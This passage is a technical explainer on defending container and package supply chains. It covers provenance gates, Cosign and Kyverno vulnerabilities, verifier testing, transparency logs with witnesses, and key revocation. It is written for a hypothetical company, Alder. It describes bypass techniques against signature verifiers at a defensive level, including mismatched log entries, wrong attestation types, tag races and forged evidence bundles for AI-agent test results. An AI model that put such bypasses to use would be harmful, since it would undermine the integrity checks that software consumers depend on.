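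The second factor proves that a maintainer was present, but not that he inspected the package. According to npm's *Staged publishing*, a maintainer can now approve up to 100 packages with a single second-factor check, although the feature is still rolling out. Two such checks would have been enough to approve the 84 malicious TanStack versions, since a batch can hold only one version of each of the 42 packages. Projects that release many packages together need this convenience, but their maintainers are also the least likely to open every file.

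Every release now waits for a person, including an urgent fix that is ready at night. Since version 11.5, pnpm has also ranked a staged release above one from a trusted publisher, so once a project stages one release, pnpm refuses any later unstaged release for users of no-downgrade. In the study, seven recently updated packages installed under pnpm 10 but failed under pnpm 12. Five of the failures came after a project had staged one release but not a later one.

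### Requiring evidence of source review

The rules so far check how a package reached the registry. SLSA's Source Track covers how a change got into the source code, and its *Source* requirements define four levels.

| Level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Source 1 | The code is in a version control system |
| Source 2 | The system preserves the history of each branch and records who changed it, when and how |
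| Source 3 | The system continuously enforces the organisation's own rules on protected branches |
| Source 4 | Two trusted people agree to every change to a protected branch |

The source-control system issues a statement for each commit, giving the commit's hash, its repository and the level it meets. Alder's gate can use this to check the commit in the build provenance, an entry it has so far ignored. It looks up the statement for that commit and refuses the image if the level is too low. In the notation of the gate's rule, there must be a further statement *q* from a source-control system that Alder trusts, such that

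commit(*s*) ∈ subject(*q*) ∧ level(*q*) ≥ 4

Requiring Source Level 4 would have exposed two of the 2026 attacks, though not the one on TanStack, if the host had issued source statements and consumers had checked them. The dforge-mcp attacker pushed his change straight to main, so it had no second approval. The Red Hat attacker's commits were on unprotected throwaway branches, which couldn't have qualified for that level. Source statements also help show whether someone had just switched off the review requirement, which build provenance doesn't show. Under SLSA's rules, a commit that reaches main while a control is off breaks that control's continuity, and the project has to establish it again from a new commit.

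The review has to cover the final version of a change, so a developer can't get approval and then add something. Approval for one branch doesn't carry over to another, except in well-understood automatic merges. But an organisation may permanently exempt a trusted bot from review. SLSA's example is Dependabot, which updates a project's dependencies. If Alder let such a bot merge updates unreviewed, a malicious version of a dependency could enter the pricing service through a commit that still counts as Source 4.

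The track also can't measure how carefully people review. An earlier draft, SLSA's *Source integrity threats*, excludes three cases from its scope: two trusted people who conspire, a reviewer who misses a disguised flaw, and a reviewer who approves without looking.

Requiring a second person to review each change slows down urgent fixes and excludes any project with one maintainer. If Alder required Source 4 for every npm package in the pricing image, it would have to refuse many legitimate packages or exempt them one by one. The requirement is far more practical for Alder's own 40 repositories, because Alder can assign the reviewers.

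## Errors in the software that verifies attestations

All the rules so far work only if the verifying software applies them. A verifier can skip a comparison that its policy requires and still report success, and an engineer who sees "verified" can't tell that this happened.

One common cause is a program that looks for problems and accepts the artifact if it finds none. If a missing field or an unreadable file keeps the program from looking, it also finds none. Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, calls this a vacuous pass. Alder's rule requires that *some* attestation in *S* passes every check, so it refuses an image with no attestations. A programmer might instead write a loop that goes through the provenance statements and stops at the first bad one:

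for every *s* in *S*, check(*s*)

If *S* is empty, the loop never finds a bad statement, and the image passes. Cosign, Sigstore's tool for signing and verifying software, had a flaw with a similar effect in 2022. According to Hill, the tool could report success when an artifact had a validly signed attestation but none of the type the user requested.

### The comparisons a verifier must make

A keyless attestation comes with a signature, a certificate and a log entry. Each of these can be genuine and still belong to a different image, so the verifier must check that they belong together and satisfy the policy.

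| Binding | What the verifier must compare | What can pass if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Signature to payload | The signature with the exact bytes of the statement | A statement that someone edited after signing |
| Payload to artifact | The digest in the statement with the digest of the image about to run | A genuine attestation for another image |
| Certificate to identity | The identity and its issuer with those in the policy | An image signed by a stranger with a genuine certificate |
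| Log entry to signature | The digest, signature and public key in the entry with those under verification | A signature that nobody logged |
| Attestation type to policy | The predicate type with the type the policy requires | A signed scan report in place of provenance |

The log binding is easy to overlook because a correct log proof establishes only that some entry is in the log, not that the entry belongs to the image being verified. Fotiou and colleagues' verifier needs no separate comparison because it computes the expected entry from the image's digest, signature and certificate, then checks the log proof against that entry. If an attacker substitutes another image's proof, the check fails.

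These errors differ from a policy that omits a field, where the verifier correctly applies a rule that is too weak.

### A log entry for a different signature

In January 2026, Cosign's developers fixed a flaw in the log binding, CVE-2026-22703. (CVE numbers identify entries in a public catalogue of software flaws.) GitLab's *CVE-2026-22703* (2026) reproduces the advisory. Cosign is supposed to verify Rekor's signature on a log entry *e* and then make three comparisons:

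digest(*e*) = *H*(*a*) ∧ signature(*e*) = signature(*s*) ∧ key(*e*) = key(*s*)

Under some settings, the affected versions confirmed that the entry came from Rekor but did not enforce these comparisons, so they accepted any genuine entry, even one for unrelated software.

The attacker still needs a signature the gate accepts, so the flaw helps only someone who has already stolen a key or an identity token. Suppose an attacker has copied Alder's long-lived key, and Alder's gate requires a log entry. Normally, he would have to log the malicious image's signature to get the image admitted, and Alder's security team could find it there. The flaw lets him attach an unrelated entry and keep the real signature out of the log. If he had stolen an identity token instead, Fulcio would still have recorded his certificate in its own public log, leaving one trace of the theft.

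Cosign's developers had dealt with this binding before. Ecosyste.ms, which republishes security advisories, describes a fix in version 1.5.2 that made Cosign compare the signature in Rekor's response with the one being verified. According to GitLab's page, the developers had also fixed the 2026 flaw once already, then accidentally undid the fix while reorganising the code. They have since added tests to catch another regression.

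### A valid signature on the wrong kind of statement

The second flaw, CVE-2026-39395, affects the Cosign command that verifies an attestation for an ordinary file rather than a container image. According to OSV's *Cosign's verify-blob-attestation reports false positive when payload parsing fails* (2026), Cosign could print "Verified OK" for a signed payload that it couldn't parse, and it could accept an attestation of a different type from the one the user had required. This happened because Cosign mishandled errors from the type check for older attestation bundles and detached signatures, and skipped the check for the newer bundle format.

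If Alder configured Cosign to require SLSA provenance for a vendor's file, an affected version could still accept a signed scan report of that file. The attacker wouldn't need to steal a key, because a genuine statement of another type would be enough. The malformed payload is harder to exploit, since someone with an accepted key has to sign it first.

The affected versions and conditions for the two flaws come from the advisories, from MITRE's *Cosign verification accepts any valid Rekor entry under certain conditions* (2026), and from Docker's *CVE-2026-22703*. Cosign 1 doesn't have the log flaw, according to Docker.

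| | CVE-2026-22703 | CVE-2026-39395 |
|---|---|---|
| Affected versions | Cosign 2 before 2.6.2 and Cosign 3 before 3.0.4 | All versions before 2.6.3, and Cosign 3 before 3.0.6 |
| Conditions | The trust root comes from a file or an automatic download, and the user hasn't supplied Rekor's public key separately | The user runs verify-blob-attestation without setting the check-claims option to true |
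| Default settings | Affected in Cosign 2, safe in Cosign 3 | Not stated in the advisory |
| Remedy | Upgrade to 2.6.2 or 3.0.4 | Upgrade to 2.6.3 or 3.0.6 |
| Workaround | Supply Rekor's public key directly | Always set check-claims to true |
| Severity, out of 10 | 5.5 | 4.3 |

The moderate scores seem fair, because neither flaw lets a stranger sign as Alder. But the log flaw removes evidence when Alder needs it, after someone has stolen a key. MITRE's record from 12 January lists no known exploitation.

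The Go programming language's vulnerability database lists a third Cosign flaw from 2026. If a user had turned off log verification, Cosign accepted signatures with expired intermediate certificates, which link the signer's certificate to the root.

### Removing checks to see whether the tests notice

Cosign had flaws in its log and type checks in 2022 and again in 2026, which raises the question of how many of a verifier's checks could stop working without any of its tests failing. Hill measured this on his own verifier, which checks bundles of evidence behind published test results for AI agents. Each bundle contains result files, their hashes and some headline numbers, and the verifier recalculates the numbers from the files.

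An outside engineer, Giulio D'Erme, forged a bundle that claimed 9,999 verdicts when the real evidence contained three. He replaced the evidence file with the four characters "null" and updated its hash to match. The verifier then had no evidence to recalculate from, so it found no mismatch and accepted the bundle.

Hill merged D'Erme's fix and then found four more forgeries. In one, he deleted the identifiers that tie a result to its test setup. The verifier rejected the bundle if the identifiers were changed, but it skipped the comparison when a value was missing, so it accepted the bundle without them. In another, he capitalised the severity labels on failed tests. The verifier didn't recognise "Critical" with a capital C and gave it no weight, so a vulnerability score of 0.45 became 0.

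He then found 112 statements in the code that reject a bundle. He disabled them one at a time, and each time he reran the test suite, checked that a valid bundle still passed, and tried 16 deliberately corrupted bundles. If none of the results changed, the verifier could have lost that statement without anyone noticing.

| State of the verifier | Refusals in the count | Removals that the tests caught |
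|---|---|---|
| Before the fixes | 112 | 37 |
| After Hill fixed the four flaws | 119 | 39 |
| After he added 75 tests for the untested refusals | 119 | 112 |
| Later version, excluding three unreachable refusals | 143 | 143 |

Fixing the known flaws barely changed the result. The tests still caught only 37 of the original 112 removals, and they covered two of the seven refusals that the fixes added. The corrupted bundles alone caught 10. They could have caught at most 16, because each bundle can expose at most one missing refusal. If a bundle triggers two refusals, the verifier still rejects it when either one is removed.

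Hill's measurement also produced a vacuous pass. His first run after the fixes scored 119 out of 119, but two tests were already failing before he removed anything, so every removal looked as if the tests had caught it.

The study covers only one verifier, and Hill wrote it, its tests and the measuring tool. The rise to 112 is partly a result of the study's design, since he wrote each new test to catch the removal of one refusal. Some of the 75 refusals that the tests missed at first may have been redundant or unreachable. The figures therefore can't show how many checks go untested in Cosign or Kyverno.

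The method also can't find a check that nobody wrote. D'Erme found that the version of the verifier that scored 143 out of 143 still accepted a bundle in which one file was only a link to a file elsewhere on the computer. The method does run quickly, taking less than six minutes for all 143 removals on an ordinary Apple computer.

Alder can borrow the idea without changing Cosign's code. It could keep one genuine image that must pass and five test images, each breaking only one of the five bindings, and run them all after every upgrade. The tests should also check why each bad image was refused. On a Windows copy of Hill's project, changed line endings broke the files' hashes. All 20 corrupted bundles in the later version still failed, but 14 no longer failed for the intended reason.

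### Checking one image and running another

A verifier can make every comparison correctly and still check a different image from the one the cluster runs. Engineers often request an image by tag, a movable label such as "stable". In December 2022, Kyverno's developers fixed CVE-2022-47633, a flaw that let two lookups of the same tag return different images.

According to Kyverno (2022), versions 1.8.3 and 1.8.4 contacted the registry once to verify the signature and again to get the digest for the cluster. ARMO, the security company whose researcher found the flaw, explains that a malicious registry could return the signed image the first time and an unsigned one the second time. Kyverno would then approve the request and insert the unsigned image's digest.

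The attacker had to control a trusted registry, or a proxy that a workload used to reach one. Nirmata's *Kyverno CVE-2022-47633 affecting image verification* (2022) rates the attack's complexity as high for this reason, although the flaw still scored 8.1 out of 10. Such control is plausible. Kalu and Davis point out that attackers broke into RubyGems.org, the Ruby package registry, in 2013, and that a bug there in 2016 could have let someone replace certain uploaded packages.

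Version 1.8.5 fixed the flaw a week after the report. Kyverno also recommends accepting images only from trusted registries, and claims that this would have prevented the attack. The restriction would stop an attack through a malicious proxy, but not one through a trusted registry that an attacker controls, which Kyverno lists as another route. A better remedy is to look up the tag once, verify the resulting digest and run the image with that digest. Alder could also write the digest into its deployment files at release time, so the cluster never looks up a tag.

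According to the vulnerability database GCVE, a request could also bypass some policies in Kyverno versions before 1.10.0 if it included a field that Kubernetes uses to mark objects for deletion. Alder's test images should therefore go through the cluster's normal deployment process, because running Cosign on them directly wouldn't reveal this kind of bypass.

### A gate that doesn't answer

Kubernetes contacts the gate, an admission controller, over the network, and a setting determines what happens if the gate doesn't respond. If the gate fails open, Kubernetes admits the image unchecked, so an attacker who can crash or overload the gate doesn't need an attestation. If it fails closed, Kubernetes refuses the request, so an outage blocks every deployment, including urgent fixes.

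GCVE's *Kyverno Controller Denial of Service via forEach Mutation Panic* (2026) illustrates the drawback of failing closed. Anyone with permission to create a policy could write one that repeatedly crashed Kyverno's background controller. The same bug made the admission controller drop connections and block all matching operations. Deleting the policy stopped the crashes, and OSV's *CVE-2026-41485* (2026) lists versions 1.16.4 and 1.17.2 as the permanent fix. In a cluster that fails open, the dropped connections would probably have let images in unchecked.

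For a production cluster, Alder should set the gate to fail closed and run several copies of it on separate machines. The components that restart the gate need a narrow exemption, or the gate could block its own recovery. Where Alder lets the gate fail open, a separate job should check the running images afterwards and alert someone to any that the gate would have rejected.

### Overrides and edited policies

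An emergency override lets engineers deploy an image when the gate is broken or a fix can't wait for a new attestation. If any developer can switch it on by adding a label to a request, an attacker who takes over one developer's account can too. The override should therefore require approval from two people, cover only one digest and expire within hours. Each use should trigger an alert and leave a record outside the cluster, where the attacker can't delete it. Alder should put the image through the normal checks once the emergency is over.

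An attacker who can edit the policy doesn't need an override. He can add his own repository to *R* or switch Kyverno to a mode that reports violations without blocking them. He can also add a certificate authority he controls to the trust root, then issue himself a certificate for release.yml in alder/pricing. This is harder to spot because the list of accepted repositories and workflows stays the same. In Fotiou and colleagues' design, each site's policy contains both the certificate authority's key and the authorised identities, so an attacker with write access to the policy can change either.

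Permission to write policies can be dangerous even when it is limited to one part of a cluster. Kubernetes divides a cluster into namespaces, and Alder might let each team write policies for its own. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-22039* describes how someone with only that permission could make Kyverno send requests to the rest of the cluster under Kyverno's own account. The attacker could do anything that account had permission to do, including read other teams' data. *Kyverno Security Advisory* (Bugwadia, 2026) reported no evidence of attacks when the fix came out in January.

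Versions 1.15.3 and 1.16.3 fixed the flaw in one policy feature. According to the vulnerability tracker Intruder, a related feature had the same flaw and still let a team's administrator read configuration data from any namespace. Kyverno's developers fixed that feature in version 1.17.2. As in Hill's study, the fix for the reported flaw left similar code unprotected.

Besides upgrading, Alder should let only a few people create policies of any kind. It should keep the policy and trust root in a repository where a second person must approve every change, and let only an automated job copy them into the cluster. A program outside the cluster can then compare the gate's live settings with the approved version and raise an alert if they differ.

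## What transparency logs prevent and what they only reveal

An attacker with a credential that Alder's policy accepts can get a malicious image past the gate even when the gate works correctly. A transparency log doesn't stop him, but it can force him to leave a public record, which gives Alder a chance to find the image and withdraw it.

The idea of transparency logs comes from website certificates. In 2011, intruders at the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar issued hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google's sites. Someone used that certificate to intercept the traffic of users in Iran. The interception worked for weeks because browsers trusted DigiNotar and Google had no routine way to learn which certificates other companies had issued in its name.

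Certificate Transparency, a system of public certificate logs, addresses this type of attack. According to *SoK* (2023), a survey of transparency technologies, its designers accepted that they couldn't prevent false certificates and tried to expose them instead. Browsers accept a certificate only if it comes with signed receipts from different logs, which makes it harder for a certificate authority and a log operator to hide a certificate together. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017) says that requiring receipts effectively forces authorities to log every certificate. Without this requirement, an intruder could leave the false ones out.

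Rekor applies the same idea to software signatures.

### Proving that an entry is in the log

Suppose a log has eight entries, *e*1 to *e*8, and *e*3 records the signature on Alder's pricing image. The log's software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. The hashes form a Merkle tree, and the last one is its root.

*h*1 = *H*(*e*1), and so on up to *h*8 = *H*(*e*8)

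*h*12 = *H*(*h*1, *h*2), and likewise *h*34, *h*56 and *h*78

*h*1234 = *H*(*h*12, *h*34) and *h*5678 = *H*(*h*56, *h*78)

root = *H*(*h*1234, *h*5678)

The log operator signs the root together with the number of entries, and this signed statement is called a checkpoint. To verify that *e*3 is in the tree, Alder's gate needs the checkpoint and an inclusion proof, which here consists of the hashes *h*4, *h*12 and *h*5678.

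1. The gate hashes *e*3 to get *h*3.
2. It combines *h*3 with *h*4 to get *h*34.
3. It combines *h*12 with *h*34 to get *h*1234.
4. It combines *h*1234 with *h*5678 and compares the result with the root in the checkpoint.

If someone changes even one character of *e*3, every hash computed from it changes too, and the final comparison fails.

Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. The proof for a log with *n* entries needs at most log₂ *n* hashes, rounded up, which is 10 for a thousand entries, 20 for a million and 32 for four billion. At 32 bytes per hash, the largest of these proofs is about a kilobyte, so the gate never has to download the log.

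An inclusion proof covers only one state of the log. The operator could later remove *e*3 and sign a new root, and a consistency proof guards against this. Suppose the log had six entries yesterday and has eight today:

yesterday's root = *H*(*h*1234, *h*56)

today's root = *H*(*h*1234, *H*(*h*56, *h*78))

The operator supplies *h*1234, *h*56 and *h*78, and anyone with both checkpoints can recompute both roots. If the results match the roots in the checkpoints, the first six entries are the same in both trees. If the operator had altered *e*3 overnight, *h*1234 would have changed, and no three hashes would produce both roots.

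### What a required log entry guarantees

Alder can make the log proof a condition of admission, as Fotiou and colleagues do in their gate. The guarantee is then:

if the gate accepts *a* on the strength of *s*, then *s* has an entry in a tree whose root the log operator signed

A thief with a copy of Alder's long-lived key can still sign a malicious image in secret, but the signature is useless until he logs it. *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) describes a smaller log system built around this rule. Its verifiers reject any signature without proof of logging, so a key's owner can find every signature they would accept.

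The guarantee fails if the verifier doesn't check that the log entry belongs to the signature, as happened with Cosign. It also has little value if the people who read the log are shown different entries from the ones the gate receives.

Rekor doesn't check whether Alder meant to sign anything. The security company Trail of Bits warns in *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) that an attacker using a compromised identity can have a malicious entry recorded like any other. Evidence against the log operator is stronger than evidence against a signer. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* notes that an operator who deletes an entry leaves cryptographic proof of the deletion, whereas a suspicious certificate doesn't conclusively prove misconduct. In most cases, only the owner of the name in an entry can say whether the entry is false.

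A log can prevent one kind of attack. The Go programming language has a public log of the digest of every module version, and Go's tools compare each new download with it. An attacker who controls a download server therefore can't give one victim a different file under an existing version number. He could still publish a malicious new version, which would get its own valid entry.

### From a log entry to a refused image

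After a forger's signature enters the log, several things have to happen before gates refuse the image. A monitor, which is a program or service that looks for entries under particular identities, has to read the entry. The owner has to recognise it as false and warn consumers, and their gates have to block the image. Malicious deployments continue until the last of these steps:

bad deployments = deployment rate × total delay

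Suppose Alder sells its pricing service to other freight companies, which run the service's image in their own clusters. Together, these companies start 40 new copies an hour. A thief with Alder's key logs a signature for a malicious image and puts the image in Alder's registry under the usual tag.

| Step | Delay |
|---|---|
| An hourly monitor reads the entry | 30 minutes on average |
| An engineer establishes that no release produced it | 2 hours |
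| Alder warns its customers | 30 minutes |
| The customers' gates start to refuse the image | 1 hour |
| Total | 4 hours |

At 40 deployments an hour, the customers start 160 malicious copies. If the monitor ran every minute instead of every hour, they would start about 140. If the alert arrived at night and nobody looked at it for ten hours, they would start 560. Alder would therefore gain more from having someone on call than from a faster monitor.

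Fotiou and colleagues calculate that the detection delay can't exceed the interval between the monitor's checks. This limit applies only to the first row of the table, because they assume that Alder recognises a false entry as soon as the monitor reads it.

The count of malicious deployments starts when the entry is added to the log, because the gates refuse the image until then. Some logs first return a signed receipt that commits the operator to adding the entry later. Fotiou and colleagues found that entries typically appeared in Rekor about 12 minutes after submission, and they report that some website-certificate logs take up to 24 hours. If the customers' gates accepted a receipt instead of proof that the entry is in the log, a 12-minute delay would add eight malicious deployments and a 24-hour delay would add 960. The researchers recommend that a cluster prepare an image when it gets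 the receipt but run it only after verifying the proof.

They also suggest that gates refuse an image until its entry has been in the log for a set time. In this example, 40 malicious copies would start with a three-hour wait and none with a four-hour wait. The wait would also delay urgent fixes, as waiting periods for npm packages do.

The gate has to measure this wait from when the entry was logged, not from the signing time. With Rekor v2, an attacker could get a timestamp from the separate authority, wait four hours, and log the entry just before the attack. A gate could prevent this by saving a checkpoint every hour and accepting only images whose entries were already in the log four hours earlier.

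### Which false entries an owner can recognise

The two hours in the table apply only if Alder can tell a false entry from a real one, which depends on how the attacker got the signature.

| Attack | What the log shows | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uses a stolen key on another machine | A signature that matches no release | Comparison with Alder's release records |
| Someone builds from a throwaway branch | An unusual ref | A filter on the ref |
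| Malicious code steals an identity token from a release job | A genuine run, but an extra signature | Comparison with the workflow's own signing step |
| Malicious code changes the image during the build | A genuine run and its normal signature | Nothing in the log |

A stolen key is the easiest case to detect because a program can check the log entries under Alder's key, without human judgement, and raise an alert for any that Alder's release system didn't create. The branch names in the Red Hat attack would have been nearly as easy to spot.

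The log is much less useful against a compromised builder. The real workflow creates the entry during a real release, so the entry matches Alder's release records. The entry contains the malicious image's hash, but Alder can't tell that the hash is wrong unless someone builds the same source elsewhere and compares the results.

In the TanStack attack, an outside researcher found the malicious packages after about 20 minutes, according to InfoQ (2026) and heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* (2026), though TanStack's own timeline suggests closer to half an hour. The transparency log probably played no part in the discovery, since anyone can inspect npm packages directly. Monitoring TanStack's signing identity would have shown certificates for the usual workflow, on the main branch, during two genuine release runs.

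### A log that shows two histories

The example so far assumes that the gates and the monitor read the same log. An attacker who controls Rekor's signing key as well as Alder's could create a split view by serving the gates a tree that contains his malicious entry and serving Alder's monitor a tree without it. Each tree would have valid checkpoints and proofs.

Neither the gate nor the monitor can detect a split view alone. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) explains that each needs information about the other's checkpoints from someone other than the log operator. Having every client compare checkpoints with every other client would be hard to build and wouldn't scale, so the paper proposes witnesses.

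A witness stores the last checkpoint it signed for each log. When the operator sends a new one, the witness requires a valid consistency proof between the two before signing. It doesn't check the contents of the entries, so one witness can serve many kinds of log, as transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains. If the operator creates two conflicting histories of a log, a witness that has signed one can't sign the other, because no consistency proof connects them.

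The gate accepts a checkpoint only if at least *N* of its *M* witnesses have signed it. Any two groups of *N* witnesses share at least 2*N* − *M* members. With five witnesses and a threshold of three, two groups may share only one witness, and an attacker who controls it can get two conflicting histories signed. With a threshold of four, the groups share at least three, so the attacker would have to control at least three witnesses.

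*Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) proposed an early system of this kind. Clients can verify the witnesses' signatures without contacting anyone, so the method works even if an attacker controls the victim's internet connection. A threshold of witness signatures prevents the gate from accepting a split view, which a later comparison would only reveal.

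The monitor has to rely on the same witnesses as the gate. A message on the mailing list of Sigsum, the log system Rudberg describes, considers a client and a monitor that trust entirely different witnesses. The log could then show each group its own tree without anyone noticing.

Witness networks are still at an early stage. transparency.dev reports that trusted custodians run 15 ArmoredWitness devices, which are small purpose-built computers. But one team at Google, TrustFabric, operates the network, so the devices don't amount to 15 independent parties. transparency.dev also lists Google-run staging witnesses, with production versions still in preparation. IPng's *Certificate Transparency* describes an independent operator that runs testing and staging witnesses and is still building its production one.

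### What Rekor provides today

Sigstore released Rekor v2 in October 2025 and intended to make it the default for signing, but its public service will now keep using v1 by default "for the foreseeable future". Sigstore wants to avoid disrupting users twice, because the move to v2 and the coming switch to quantum-resistant cryptography would each break older client software.

| | Rekor v1 | Rekor v2 |
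|---|---|---|
| Use for signing | Default | Available to those who opt in |
| Signed time | From the log | From a separate timestamp authority |
| Structure | Billions of entries | A new, smaller log each year |
| Reading in bulk | One entry at a time | Bundles of 256 entries |
| Search | Limited index, with no search by workflow identity | None yet; Sigstore plans a separate service |

Sigstore wrote in the October 2025 announcement that it would soon build witnessing into v2. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*, which documents the signing of a project called AICR, lists witnessing as a v2 feature but doesn't mention any client that checks the witnesses' signatures. Alder should assume that its gate doesn't protect against a split view unless the gate's verifier requires a set number of witness signatures.

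Sigstore's Python client requires an inclusion proof every time it signs or verifies, according to its release notes, and looks one up online if the signature came without it. NVIDIA's signing tool does not use v2 without a timestamp authority, because the verifier would otherwise have no trusted time. NVIDIA requires Cosign 3.0.1 or later to verify v2 signatures on files.

NVIDIA moved AICR to v2 mainly so it could monitor its own signing identity. On v1, it would have to scan the whole public log to find its entries, and NVIDIA measured the scan as about 50 times slower than the log grew. Reading v2 is about a hundred times faster, so a single process can keep up.

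Moving Alder's own releases to v2 wouldn't be enough, however, if its gate still accepted new signatures logged in v1. An attacker with a stolen credential could log a signature in v1, which Alder isn't monitoring. NVIDIA's verifier accepts both versions, partly because its older releases are in v1. Alder could restrict v1 entries to releases it made before the switch. For keyless signatures, it could also monitor Fulcio's certificate log. Sigstore's *Security model* describes that log as a protection against a compromised identity provider, and a forger who needs a Fulcio certificate can't avoid the log by choosing another version of Rekor.

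### Who reads the log

Under Sigstore's security model, long-term trust in the log depends on monitoring. There seems to be no public count of projects that monitor their own entries, but indirect evidence suggests that few do.

Kalu and colleagues interviewed 17 security practitioners from 13 organisations. Eight used Rekor, three of them only in a pilot. The researchers heard "very little mention" of monitoring or witnessing for either Rekor or Fulcio, and one participant complained about the effort of monitoring. This is weak evidence that monitoring is rare, since participants may not have mentioned everything they did, and the researchers recruited many of them through personal contacts. But all 17 were experts in the field, so monitoring is probably no more common among ordinary projects.

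The tools have also been slow to mature. Rekor's public log opened in 2021, but in December 2025 Trail of Bits was still preparing rekor-monitor, Sigstore's monitoring program, for production use. A project with a GitHub repository can now run it as a ready-made workflow. A hosted service that sends alerts to anyone who enters an identity in a web form was still only a possible next step, although Go developers already have one, GopherWatch. According to its blog, Sigstore has offered a searchable copy of the log since August 2025, but users have to trust that the copy is complete.

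Website owners faced the same burden earlier. Dahlberg and Pulls (2017), in *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs*, explain that a monitor must run continuously and keep copies of the logs, so many owners rely on a company to do it, which they must then trust. *SoK* warns that monitors can't guarantee they have fetched every certificate, so a false one may go unnoticed in the log. Dahlberg and Pulls propose an extension that lets owners verify the company's notifications.

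*Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) considers a website owner who finds a false certificate after a hired monitor raised no alarm. It proposes receipts that can show whether the monitor was at fault, and suggests testing monitors at random or using several to check one another. Alder could test its monitoring by signing a harmless file outside its normal release process. If no alert follows, either the monitor missed the entry or the alert didn't reach anyone.

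### Privacy and private logs

Outsiders can also learn about Alder's work from a public log. Each keyless entry contains a certificate that names the repository and workflow, so competitors could see that alder/pricing exists and how often Alder releases it. Attackers can use this information too. Fotiou and colleagues cite research on attackers who watched certificate logs for new websites to target.

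Five of the six participants who reported problems with Rekor to Kalu and colleagues named privacy. Some companies avoid the log and lose the record it would have given them. Recent v2 clients reduce the exposure slightly by sending only a hash of the attestation to the log, but the certificate still reveals the repository's name.

Another participant saw no value in the log because his customers' isolated networks couldn't reach Rekor. This objection is weaker now because an inclusion proof can be shipped with the image, and a gate that already has the log's public key can verify the proof offline. But if the owner later finds that the entry is false, that information can't reach the isolated network.

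Alder could run its own private Rekor, though only two of the 17 participants had managed to deploy a private Sigstore service. Red Hat sells a version with a built-in monitor, which in Red Hat's example checks the log's consistency every minute. A private log keeps repository names inside the company, but outside researchers can't search it for suspicious entries. An intruder with enough access to Alder's systems might control the signing service, the log and the monitor, and could then rewrite the log's history.

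Outside witnesses would make that harder. They need only the log's name, its size and some hashes to countersign each checkpoint, so Alder could keep the entries private. If an intruder later deleted a signing record, he couldn't produce a valid consistency proof, and the witnesses would refuse to sign the new checkpoint. Alder itself would still have to recognise the false entry.

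## Rotating and revoking signing keys

Suppose Alder's monitor finds a log entry that no release produced, and the engineers conclude that someone has copied the company's long-lived signing key. The response involves three separate actions, though people often call all of them "rotating the key".

| Act | Change to the gate | Effect on the thief |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation: Alder creates a new key and signs its releases with it | The new key joins *K* | None |
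| Revocation: Alder's gates stop accepting the old key | The old key leaves *K* | His signatures no longer get images admitted |
| Withdrawal: Alder removes particular images that the old key signed | Their digests go on a list of forbidden digests | His images stop running |

Rotation alone doesn't stop the thief's forgeries, because the gate accepts a signature from any key in *K*. The forgeries keep passing until Alder removes the old key. Alder could easily overlook this, since its own releases work normally with the new key.

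Revoking a key can also block genuine images. Kubernetes starts a new copy of a container when a machine fails, and the new copy has to pass the gate. If Alder removes the old key while the pricing image has no other signature, the service runs until its machine fails and then can't restart. Alder should therefore check the images in use against its release records and sign their attestations again with the new key. It doesn't have to rebuild the images, because an attestation's envelope can contain several signatures.

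Withdrawing a malicious image is a separate job because the gate checks an image only when the cluster starts it. Alder has to search its clusters for the malicious digest and stop every copy. Apple can similarly withdraw individual Mac apps distributed outside its store. It scans these apps for malware, a process called notarization, and can later issue a revocation ticket for one that turns out to be malicious.

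### A key stolen on day 0 and discovered on day 10

Suppose the thief copied the key on day 0, and Alder discovered the theft on day 10 and immediately stopped signing with that key. Some of the old key's signatures are now Alder's and some are the thief's, and they all verify.

An independent timestamp helps to separate them. A timestamp authority signs a hash of the signature together with the current time, which proves that the signature existed by then. The thief can get timestamps too, but he can't get one from before day 0 unless he also controls the authority. A date inside the statement doesn't prove when it was signed, because whoever has the key can write any date.

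| Image | Signed on | With an independent timestamp | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's release | Day −20 | Trustworthy, because the thief didn't have the key yet | Looks the same as a backdated forgery |
| Alder's release | Day 4 | Needs a check against release records | Needs the same check |
| Thief's image | Day 6 | Fails that check | Can claim to be from day −20 |
| Thief's image | Day 12 | Certainly false, because Alder had stopped using the key | Can claim to be from day −20 |

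With timestamps, Alder can keep the old key in *K* under an extra condition:

if signer(*s*) is the old key, then time(*s*) < day 0

The gate then accepts the release from day −20 and refuses the other three images. Alder can restore its release from day 4 by checking it and signing it with the new key. If Alder instead set the cutoff at day 10, when it discovered the theft, the gate would admit the image that the thief signed on day 6.

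Without timestamps, Alder has to check every image the key signed against release records that the thief couldn't edit. Timestamping the signatures on day 11 is too late, since it would prove only that they existed by then.

If Alder doesn't know when the theft happened, it has to move the cutoff back to the last time it can show that the key was safe. Suppose the logs show only that an intruder entered the build system sometime in the 60 days before the discovery. The cutoff is then day −50, and Alder must also check the release from day −20. If the logs show nothing, the only safe cutoff is the day Alder created the key, and Alder can no longer use timestamps to clear any release. Microsoft was in a similar position after Storm-0558, because the stolen key dated from 2016 and the date of the theft had not been established.

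Apple uses timestamps to deal with certificate expiry. An Apple engineer explains in *Expired Developer ID Installer and application certificates*, a thread on the company's developer forum, that the signer's certificate must have been valid at the time of signing. Software submitted for notarization therefore needs a secure timestamp. Revocation is harsher because, according to Apple's *Account Help*, users can no longer install an app signed with a revoked certificate, or launch it if it is already installed. This applies even to apps signed before a key was stolen, so revocation blocks genuine apps along with forgeries.

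### Short-lived certificates

With keyless signing, an attacker with a stolen identity token can sign for only a few minutes, but the signatures stay valid after the certificate expires. Otherwise, Alder couldn't deploy a genuine image a week after signing it. The Eclectic Light Company's *Can you still run old App Store apps?* (2026) describes the same principle on the Mac, where a trusted timestamp usually keeps a third-party app usable after its certificate expires, provided nobody has revoked the certificate.

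Alder also has no old key to revoke. The certificate has already expired, and the entry in *K* is the identity of release.yml on main. The next genuine release will need that identity, so Alder has to refuse something narrower.

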